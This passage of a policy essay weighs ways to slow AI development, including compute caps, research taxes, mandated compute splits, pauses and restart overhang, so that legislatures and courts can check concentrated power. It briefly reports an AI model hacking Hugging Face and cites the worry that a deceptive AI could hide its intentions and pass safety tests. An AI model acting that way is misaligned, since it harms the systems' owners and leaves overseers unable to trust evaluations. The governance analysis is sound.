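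People who want power can also use the time. During a slowdown, a head of state can keep packing the courts, and a company can keep lobbying and donating to campaigns. A company that fears a law four years away has four years to weaken the bill. The law's supporters get the same four years, but they may have less money and find it harder to stay organized.

Checks on power may also weaken during a slowdown. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and productive, and one that relies on human soldiers and officials has to worry about whether they will obey. If AI does the work, people may still vote and choose what to buy, but with much less leverage. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each employer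 or ministry replaces its staff to save money.

Kokotajlo puts the argument more bluntly in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He says people who lose their jobs also lose political power, because governments have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Political scientists have long said something similar about oil states, whose governments don't depend on taxing their citizens. Norway is the usual counterexample, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

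Slowing AI development would not stop this process. According to 80,000 Hours, even AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. In the AI 2040 scenario, which includes a long slowdown, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. People would keep their leverage for longer than in a fast takeoff, but a legislature that spent ten years on a law might no longer be able to enforce it.

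### Shortening the response

Institutions could also respond faster, with help from AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that superintelligent advisers would help, perhaps significantly, though people would still slow decisions down. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo likewise expects that people whose AI assistants think a hundred times faster could adapt more quickly than people have before.

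How much this helps depends on which steps get faster. Suppose the four years consist of six months to notice a danger, 12 to understand it, 18 to decide what to do and 12 to enforce the decision. AI that reads incident reports and explains them to legislators might make the first two steps ten times faster. It would shorten notice periods, votes and appeals by less. Alternatively, a legislature could pass a law in advance that takes effect automatically when AI systems pass a certain test. That would remove the two middle steps from the response, since legislators would have studied the danger and voted beforehand.

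| Approach | Response time | Slowdown needed for a six-month window |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 48 months | 8-fold |
| AI help with noticing and understanding | 31.8 months | 5.3-fold |
| Law passed in advance | 18 months | 3-fold |
| Both | 12.6 months | 2.1-fold |

Judging from these invented numbers, deciding early could matter more than understanding events faster. If the legislature waited for the warning, deciding and enforcing would still take 30 months, even if it understood the warning instantly. But to pass a law in advance, legislators have to guess which test to use, and a company might find ways to stay just below the threshold. AI advice also has a weakness, because a legislature that gets it from the company it is trying to regulate has to trust that company's model to be accurate about the company.

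Institutions can use the leverage they still have to write rules that preserve it, such as a limit on how much military AI one person may command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures are feasible only before an intelligence explosion, including reforms of slow institutions and agreements to share power afterward. While nobody knows who will win, each party has a reason to sign such an agreement, since it may be one of the losers the agreement protects, but an obvious winner would have little reason to sign.

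On this view, the early years of a slowdown are worth more than the later ones. Kokotajlo's near-term suggestions include protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips and building up governments' own AI capacity. Whistleblowers would give earlier warning, and the other two measures would speed up enforcement. A future government that no longer needs its citizens might still repeal or ignore the rules. But openly repealing a rule is harder than acting where no rule existed, and it gives opponents a clear warning.

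### The argument from slow diffusion

All of this assumes that the window is short. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it is already long, because people and organizations change slowly however fast AI improves. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually.

A review at Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, uses law firms to illustrate the difference between invention, innovation and diffusion. Creating a new language model is an invention, using it to build a better research tool is an innovation, and persuading firms to adopt that tool is diffusion, which takes much longer. Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, according to slides for a World Bank conference. If the time available to respond runs from when the first law firm replaces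 its junior staff to when the last one does, a legislature that takes four years to act can manage without any slowdown.

Slow adoption of AI is a good answer to much of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Taxpayers and workers lose their leverage only as employers replace them, so slow adoption protects them directly. It also gives voters time to see what is happening in their own workplaces, which warns them more persuasively than a benchmark score.

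The argument applies much less to a developer or state that uses a system internally, since nobody else has to adopt it first. Kokotajlo complains on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when the world would be better off if they automated those last. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is already speeding up the company's research. A spy agency could likewise use a new hacking system while the public still had no access to the previous year's model.

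Some uses of AI also affect people who never adopted it. OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face without Hugging Face first having to buy the model, train staff on it or change its procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that one intrusion is far from control of a country, and that an AI company still needs chips, electricity and paying customers from others. Those needs slow the company down and give others something to withhold. But stealing secrets or finding flaws in weapons requires far less cooperation than automating an economy, so the time to respond to these uses could still be only months.

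Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Faster diffusion has mixed effects on the concentration of power. Courts, competitors and ministries would get systems closer to the ones insiders already have, so they could more easily notice and resist abuse. But employers and armies would also learn sooner how to do without people.

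## Limiting the computing power used to develop AI

To slow AI eightfold, a government needs an input it can reduce by a known amount. The three technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Datasets and algorithms are easy to copy, so a government would struggle to ration them. Compute is easier to limit because it requires chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool.

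### Why compute is the usual target

The standard version of this argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identify four properties that make compute a practical target:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip.
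- It is quantifiable, because engineers can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because a few companies dominate the hardest steps, such as chip design and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use, though they disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable.

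According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. Governments have also started to use compute in AI rules, though none of the three examples in GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* limits how much a developer may use. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a US executive order (since rescinded) required reports on models above 10^26, and California uses compute and revenue to decide which companies must be transparent.

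However, training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers now get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which GovAI calls inference scaling, so a model can be more capable than its training compute suggests.

Before the training run that produces a named model, companies also use computing power on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, according to Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI. The final run may account for only about a tenth of the computing power used for research, though that figure rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year.

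Epoch AI points out that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's data centers hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, but cloud businesses and other companies outside the leading laboratories together hold more. A rule that applied only to the leading developers would therefore not cover most AI chips.

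A brief from the United Nations (2025) says that inspectors could, now or in the near future, verify the amount of compute and how much of it goes to training or inference. But no government has a system ready for slowing AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build one, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

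### A cap on each training run

The oldest design limits how many operations developers may use to train a single model. It slows gains from scale, and a regulator can enforce it fairly easily because a very large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

A cap on the computing power used in training runs does little to limit research. A company can keep running small experiments and get more out of each permitted run. It can also split a run across several sites and report the pieces separately, or spend more on inference. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal for keeping AI under human control, would address inference by combining a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network with a limit on how fast a system may run.

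### A cap and a tax on research compute

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026) instead proposes limiting the total compute a company uses for research each year, including experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. Because companies test new methods by running them, this cap would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the growth of models.

The obvious ways to evade the limit are to record research as something else, such as logging an experiment as customer service, or to split a company into several firms with an allowance each. Calero suggests adding up the totals of related firms and, as a rough check on what a company reports, subtracting inference from all the compute it owns. Some cases are ambiguous even when everyone is honest, such as a model that writes training data one day and financial reports the next. Calero would count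 any compute the company controls whose output helps its research.

Calero keeps a cap on individual training runs as a backstop, since a huge run is hard to disguise as computing used to serve customers. The cap also stops a company from using its whole yearly allowance on a single model.

Calero also proposes a progressive tax on compute below the hard cap. Small developers would pay nothing, and the rate on each additional unit of compute would rise as a company approached the cap. Calero argues that caps suit harms that appear suddenly at some level of compute, while taxes suit harms that grow smoothly. Concentrated power involves both kinds. Workers lose their leverage gradually as employers replace them with AI, but the ability to break into a government's networks could arrive with a single model.

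A tax lets the most valuable research continue and raises money, but companies will pay more as AI research becomes more profitable, so the tax will slow research less unless the rate keeps rising. Calero also concedes that the companies willing to pay most may be the most dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for preserving checks on power, because a company that expects to dominate its industry or a country has the most reason to pay.

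### A required split between customers and research

Another approach is to regulate how developers divide their compute. A rule might require every developer to use 80 percent of its compute to serve customers and allow 20 percent for research. Auditors would measure how each developer divides its chips, and developers could keep earning money from their existing models.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes a stricter version. At least 70 percent of a company's compute would serve outside customers, 25 percent would go to safety research, and only 5 percent would remain for making models more capable. The company would have to publish the results and code from its safety research, with limited exceptions. Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from other research, and the publication rule is meant to work so that they don't have to, since a company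 has little reason to use its own compute on an improvement it must give to its competitors.

The main loophole is that an outside firm could pose as a customer, pay to run the company's model, generate training data with it and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers do with their models. It would also place auditors with extensive access inside the companies and protect whistleblowers.

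The Institute for Progress (IFP) has suggested a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are risky and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications.

If research is limited to a fixed percentage of a developer's compute, the amount allowed grows as the developer adds chips. A developer that cuts research from 60 to 20 percent of its compute and then doubles its stock of chips every year will, after about 19 months, be using as much compute for research as before. A regulator would have to lower the percentage repeatedly or limit total compute as well.

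The AI Futures Project raises a different objection to its own proposal, which is that a limit set at a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The project cares most about the late stages, when it thinks the risk of losing control is highest. But extra time early on may be more useful to legislatures and courts, because governments and employers still depend on people then.

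### How deep the cut would have to be

It is very uncertain how much a given cut in computing power would slow AI progress. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports a rule of thumb from the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought uses the rule to estimate how fast AI could advance if an agreement collapsed after years of building data centers. The rule can also be used to estimate how much a cut in compute would slow an intelligence explosion.

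If speed is proportional to compute raised to the power a, then 10^a = 5, so a is about 0.7. To slow progress by a factor of s, a government has to cut research compute by a factor of s^(1/0.7), or roughly s^1.43. The table applies this to the slowdowns a legislature would need if it had six months to respond, using the invented response times from earlier.

| Approach | Slowdown needed | Cut in research compute | Share left |
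|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8-fold | 20-fold | 5% |
| AI help with noticing and understanding | 5.3-fold | 11-fold | 9% |
| Law passed in advance | 3-fold | 5-fold | 21% |
| Both | 2.1-fold | 3-fold | 35% |

This estimate is an extrapolation from a guess. The rule describes what happens when developers add compute during an intelligence explosion, and nobody has tested the effect of taking away 95 percent of a leading developer's research compute. The estimate is also sensitive to the guess. If a tenfold cut slowed progress 3.5-fold instead of fivefold, an eightfold slowdown would take a 46-fold cut. If a tenfold cut slowed progress eightfold, it would be enough.

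By the same rule, the 80/20 split seems to be a mild measure. If a company now spends 60 percent of its compute on research, a threefold cut to 20 percent would slow it by a factor of about 2.2, and a cut to 5 percent would slow it by about 5.7. However, the AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute, which would reduce the 5.7-fold slowdown to about 3.5-fold.

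Other estimates turn on whether more research labor can make up for missing compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula from economics, in which the pace of software progress is

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is compute, L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems put into research, α is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, adding researchers without adding chips helps less and less, and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × K. If α is one half and ρ is −0.2, the value in one of Forethought's illustrations, the ceiling is 32 times the starting pace.

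That ceiling is proportional to K. Once a company has so many automated researchers that chips are its only constraint, cutting its compute eightfold slows its research eightfold, and a twentyfold cut is more than is needed.

The data don't settle which case is realistic. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of this formula to figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that labor could readily replace compute in one version, but not in the version that accounts for frontier experiments getting larger.

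A cap on total research compute works to some extent in either case, because automated researchers run on chips too. A company that loses nine-tenths of its research chips has to run fewer experiments or fewer automated researchers, unless it makes both more efficient.

Freezing research compute at its present level would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought simulated one with compute held constant and concluded that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recently, and might be more than ten times as fast. If it were ten times as fast, the rule of thumb implies that returning to the earlier pace would require cutting research compute 27-fold. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* is less alarming. It argues that runaway progress could be delayed even after AI does all the research,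 because some research steps have to wait for the results of others however many automated researchers a company has.

### How caps lose their grip

A cap that works at first will not keep working by itself. Barnett, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. One is better algorithms, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. By different estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold a year.

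Suppose a government caps compute at one-hundredth of what a dangerous model would need today. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could train that model under the cap after a little over four years, or after less than 14 months if they improve sixtyfold a year. The government could keep lowering the cap, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Barnett thinks compute limits would be practically useless if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train such a model.

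A cap may slow this decline. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of methods that help more at larger scales. Similarly, Calero argues that reasoning models would not have worked at the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, however much compute researchers had spent looking for them. Companies that can't train at new scales may not discover the methods that only work there. The estimates of threefold to sixtyfold come from years in which companies scaled up freely, so they could overstate progress under a cap, though they could also understate it if AI takes over the research.

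Barnett expects that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, since it could mean tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work.

Hardware is spreading too. Smugglers move chips without leaving records, and countries that want their own AI industry buy them legally. Even if most chips stay in a few large data centers, the rest could eventually be enough for a large training run. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many separate sites, which would let them use clusters that are each too small for anyone to monitor.

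Released models also weaken caps. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a training cap can't stop them from using it. Even if a company deletes an unreleased model, it can't reliably prove that no copies are left. Barnett worries particularly about models that can do AI research, because anyone running one could improve algorithms without a large training run.

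Governments can slow some of this. Barnett recommends tracking existing chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and requiring new chips to report their location. Controlling new chips is easier than finding old ones, because chips are so difficult to make that a rival supply chain would probably take decades to mature.

### What caps do to competition

A cap can reduce the leader's advantage or protect it, depending on how the government allocates compute. Suppose a leading company uses 100 units of research compute, a follower uses 20 and a newcomer wants to use 5. Each rule in the table cuts the leader to 20 units.

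| Rule | Leader | Follower | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Ceiling of 20 units per company | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Everyone cuts research by four-fifths | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Everyone may use a fifth of last year's amount | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The ceiling helps small companies most. By the ten-to-five rule, a fivefold advantage in research compute makes the leader about three times as fast as the follower, and the ceiling removes that advantage. The leader still has better models, so the follower has to move faster for a while to catch up, which it can do by copying. Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute will out-invent those with a lot, but thinks the leaders' methods could leak, which would spare the followers most of the research cost.

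Calero counts this convergence as a drawback for some risks, presumably because more companies would reach dangerous capabilities. It is mostly an advantage for preventing power concentration, since a leader with close rivals is easier to restrain. A progressive tax has a similar but weaker effect, unless the leader can afford to pay it.

A required split is close to the third row, because it cuts every company's research by a similar proportion and does not change the ratio between companies. The rule would have to exempt start-ups that have not finished their first model, because they have no customers to spend 80 percent of their compute on.

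The last row is grandfathering, in which companies receive allowances based on their past use. Governments often choose it because it wins the support of the companies they are about to regulate. The European Union gave power companies free carbon permits this way when it started its emissions market, and the companies raised their prices anyway. In AI, grandfathering would turn a temporary lead into a legal right, and a newcomer could enter only by buying an allowance from a competitor.

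Licences and compliance costs can unintentionally have a similar effect. The best measurements come from other industries. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors by 15 percent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

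Stephen Ryan, another economist, studied American cement makers after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Opening a new plant became much more expensive. Existing producers had to pay for compliance too, but Ryan found that they gained overall because fewer competitors entered the market.

Neither case involved a cap that binds only the largest companies, so they are better evidence about the paperwork around a cap than about the cap itself. They also suggest that incumbents may welcome a rule that costs them money. Sastry and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2024, warning in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware that as governments gain control over compute, corporations "may try to wield the power of the state for their own ends".

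One remedy is to exempt small companies. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, and Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale compute. A company approaching the threshold might then prefer to sell itself to an incumbent, so a regulator would want to phase in the duties and review such sales.

Limiting officials' discretion also helps. The AI Futures Project argues that a government can't easily use a uniform compute rule to punish a company it dislikes, but could do so by judging how risky each company is. Calero's design gives up part of this protection because it would raise the cap for companies whose safety plans win approval. Large companies can hire more people to write those plans, and an official could approve a friend's plan and reject an enemy's.

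Making chips easy to track can conflict with keeping power dispersed. Barnett would limit how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and have them rent compute from large cloud companies instead. A newcomer would then depend on Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which build AI models themselves or have invested billions in companies that do. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centers and chip supply spread across democratic countries. A government that followed Barnett's advice could limit the damage by requiring cloud companies to rent to their rivals on the same terms as to their own AI teams. It would need to have that rule in force before it restricted chip sales.

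## Pausing AI development and restarting it

A pause goes further than a cap on compute by halting some defined kind of AI development altogether. Somebody later has to decide to restart it. Whether courts, legislatures and rivals benefit depends on what stops, what triggers the pause, how long it lasts and who decides to end it.

If a pause stops only the training of larger models, a company whose model can find exploitable flaws in most of the software that banks run can keep using that model. If the company's own board also decides when training resumes, the pause gives people outside the company only more time.

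Four proposals make these choices very differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop very large training runs. According to Windows Central, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants a standby capability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. The fourth is an American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026.

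| Proposal | What stops | Trigger | Length | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, and research toward superintelligence | The agreement takes effect | Until superintelligence can be built safely, potentially decades | A council led by the US and China |
| Compute Pause Button | Training above a threshold, such as 10^25 operations | A training run would cross the threshold | Temporary | Regulators, who can raise the threshold on expert advice |
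| Buterin's standby cut | 90–99% of the world's available compute | Somebody judges that the period is critical | 1–2 years | Several bodies that hold approval keys |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Work on systems trained on 10^25 or more operations | The bill becomes law | Until a new department has staff and rules | In effect, the department and the president who staffs it |

### What stops

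Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would reach the lower threshold in two weeks but take four years to reach the upper one, which limits what a hidden cluster of that size could train.

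These limits apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models. This protects the companies that already have strong ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the limit, so a newcomer could not legally train a model on that scale. It could download these two open-weight models, but not the stronger models kept on developers' own servers. Better methods would normally help newcomers catch up while staying below the limit, but the agreement would also restrict research on methods, so the effect resembles grandfathering.

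Buterin's proposed cut in computing power would limit the use of AI as well as the training of new models, so it offers more protection than a training pause against a company or agency that already has the system it needs. But it would also take AI away from the courts, newspapers and rivals that might use it to resist, and somebody would have to choose who gets the remaining 1 to 10 percent.

Exemptions may matter more than any threshold. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) expects that any safety rules governments pass will by default exempt their own armed forces and companies that work closely with them. A pause with that exemption would be about the worst outcome for anyone worried about a coup, because it would stop a leader's commercial rivals while the army's contractors continued.

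The American bill is unusual in covering secret use inside a company. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A developer would therefore break the law by using its own unreleased models as researchers, which is how a private lead could grow fastest.

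### What triggers it

AI companies have promised to pause development themselves. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems became too advanced for them to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to fulfill these commitments. Even a company that kept its promise would decide for itself whether its system was safe, using evidence that outsiders can't see.

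Outsiders can check a compute threshold much more easily, which is one reason Al Ramiah and colleagues chose it. They rejected tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because such tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Buterin gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for about $6 million.

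Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep the threshold current by regularly convening an expert panel. If a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models had needed, the panel could lower the threshold. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. This is faster and still gives elected politicians a say. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

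A trigger that relies on judgment, like the "critical period" in Buterin's proposal, gives the most power to whoever makes that judgment. They could start the pause too late because they are waiting for proof, or at a moment that suits them. The American bill avoids this problem by starting its pause the day it becomes law, but that makes the trigger a vote in Congress, which can take years to arrange.

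### How long it lasts, and who ends it

If a pause has a fixed length, nobody can quietly extend it, and its length is easy to compare with the time a check takes to respond. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a tenfold change in compute changes the speed of progress about fivefold. By that rule, Buterin's compute cut would slow AI progress by a factor of 5 to 25. One year at the milder end of that range would delay progress by 9.6 months, and two years at the harsher end would delay it by 23 months.

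Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a legislature has six months between a warning and an irreversible change. The cut would lengthen that to between 16 and 29 months. A law passed in advance that takes 18 months to apply and enforce would be in time under a two-year cut but slightly too late under a one-year cut. A legislature that started from nothing and needed 48 months would be too late either way. Buterin argues that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of ordinary work. Some preparation, such as patching software, might go that fast, but a court that skipped hearings to save time would be a weaker check on power.

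As Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the American bill would end the pause when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, rather than on a fixed date. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

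This condition creates a body that can say no, which a fixed time limit does not. But a president could end the pause early by filling the department with allies who write weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Vacancies have disabled American agencies before. For most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020, the Federal Election Commission lacked the quorum it needs to enforce campaign law.

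The bill's bans on superintelligence and on the precursor traits are permanent, so part of the halt would also outlast the pause. Its sponsors say that today's models can already automate research. Reason points out that this description implies the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies have now. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supports an AI agency and thinks a pause of some years may be necessary, objects to making the bans permanent in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He also opposes one country imposing the ban alone.

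The bill, S. 5493, has not become law. The Associated Press wrote in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If the current Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it lapses and would have to be reintroduced. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only AI that builds better AI, and he hopes it might win some Republican votes.

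An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would end its pause differently. It would halt the construction of data centers until Congress passes AI legislation that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Companies that want to build again would need a new law, so members of Congress could demand something in return, such as access for independent testers. The drawback is that a Senate minority or a presidential veto could keep the moratorium in place long after most people want it gone.

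The draft international agreement would leave the decision to an executive council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want other countries to join the agreement, and perhaps the council, but they prefer to limit how many parties must consent to a change so that the council can react quickly. They admit that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think it creates less of this risk than the present course does. Most of the world's legislatures would have no vote on when AI development resumes, and even the US Congress might learn of the decision only after the two governments had made it.

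### The jump at the end

Overhang is compute or methods that accumulate unused during a slowdown and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose a pause halts large training runs for two years, while chip factories and small experiments carry on. Each year, the stock of chips doubles and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. When the pause ends, developers have four times as many chips and methods that are nine times as efficient, so they can train a model with the equivalent of 36 times as much compute as before.

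Suppose that training a model takes four months. Without the pause, a leading developer would have produced six models in those two years, each with about 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. A legislature alarmed by the second model would have had 16 months to act before the sixth. With the pause, the next model appears in month 28 and is roughly as capable as the sixth would have been. The pause has delayed that level of capability by four months, but the legislature has seen none of the five weaker models that could have warned it.

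This is close to the worst case. A company that can't train large models has less reason to buy chips, though it still needs them to serve customers and could switch them to training the day the pause ends. Researchers also learn less when they can't try their methods at scale. If the stock of chips didn't grow and methods improved only threefold over the two years, the first model after the pause would have 3 times the effective compute instead of 36. So a pause that also covers chips and research, as the draft agreement partly does, leaves less overhang but is more intrusive.

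The restart favors whoever has the most chips when the pause ends. If two companies had equal models but unequal data centers, they would stay close during the pause, but the one with more chips would take the lead within months of its end. A government could prevent this by releasing the compute in steps. If it let the permitted size of a training run double every four months, developers would need about 21 months to use up a 36-fold overhang, and each new model would give outsiders some warning of the next. The government would have to keep inspecting data centers throughout, even though companies would have a strong incentive to say that the danger had passed.

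Overhang does the most harm to institutions that wait to see a new system before acting. A legislature that passes its rules during the pause can cope with a jump in capabilities when development restarts, at least if the rules fit the new models.

### Starting earlier instead

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier so that its peak is slower, which is close to the opposite of a pause. If fewer chips exist when AI takes over the research, each doubling takes longer.

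If the stock of chips doubles each year, an explosion that starts two years earlier has a quarter of the chips at the start. By the same rule of thumb as before, it is about 2.6 times slower, so a change that would have taken six months takes about 16 months.

But starting earlier also takes away two years of preparation. Suppose one explosion would start in one year and take 16 months to become irreversible, while another would start in three years and take six months. Institutions would have 28 months from today in the first case and 42 in the second, but once the explosion had visibly begun, they would have 16 months in the first and only six in the second. Starting early is therefore better only if institutions won't act until they see the explosion begin. Their record on AI so far partly supports that assumption, but it is a pessimistic basis for policy, and starting early also gives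 people less time to learn how to control the systems.

OpenAI made a similar case in February 2023, arguing that shorter timelines were likely to bring a slower takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang. OpenAI now has so many chips that an intelligence explosion there would not start with scarce compute, so the suggestion would have been more useful several years ago.

### Whether a temporary pause becomes permanent

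The opposite worry is that development might never restart. Matthew Barnett made this argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, under restrictions with no predictable end date.

The core argument is that nobody can prove an AI system safe. The main fear is that a system will hide its intentions even under close examination. Passing a test is then weak evidence of safety, because a deceptive system would pass too. Barnett did not expect companies to prove their systems safe in six months, and doubted that they could do so in decades. Some advocates have asked for something close to proof. In its 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

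Overhang makes a pause harder to end. The longer the pause lasts, the bigger the jump people expect when it ends, so politicians become more reluctant to lift it, and extending it adds to the overhang. People who oppose AI for other reasons, such as workers afraid for their jobs, may also campaign to keep the pause. Barnett gives the example of Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power entirely.

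A very long pause would also become harder to enforce. Barnett estimated that 10^24 operations, the upper threshold in the draft agreement, cost only about $1 million in 2023. That much computation might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could undo the increase in about a decade. Barnett concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades might take a global police state, and that the resulting distrust and corruption could outlast the pause.

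The historical evidence is mixed, as Barnett acknowledged. Governments turned moratoriums on atmospheric nuclear tests and human cloning into lasting bans. But biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA within about a year, after scientists agreed on containment rules. In 2017, the US government lifted its 2014 pause on funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, after officials set up a review process. Nobody had proved the research safe in either of these two cases. They support the kind of exit in the American bill, which requires rules and a working reviewer.

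Germany is also a weaker example than it looks. Its parliament had already voted for a nuclear phase-out in 2002, and the government had postponed it only months before Fukushima. Voters had been arguing about reactors for decades, and a large majority in parliament approved the final exit. Even someone who thinks the exit was a mistake can see it as a choice that elected politicians used a pause to make. If the aim is to restrain power, an extension that a legislature openly votes for is much less worrying than one that an agency grants itself.

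Under a sunset clause, a pause lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it. This gives only partial protection, because the legislature can later make temporary powers permanent. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 of its surveillance powers an expiry date, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

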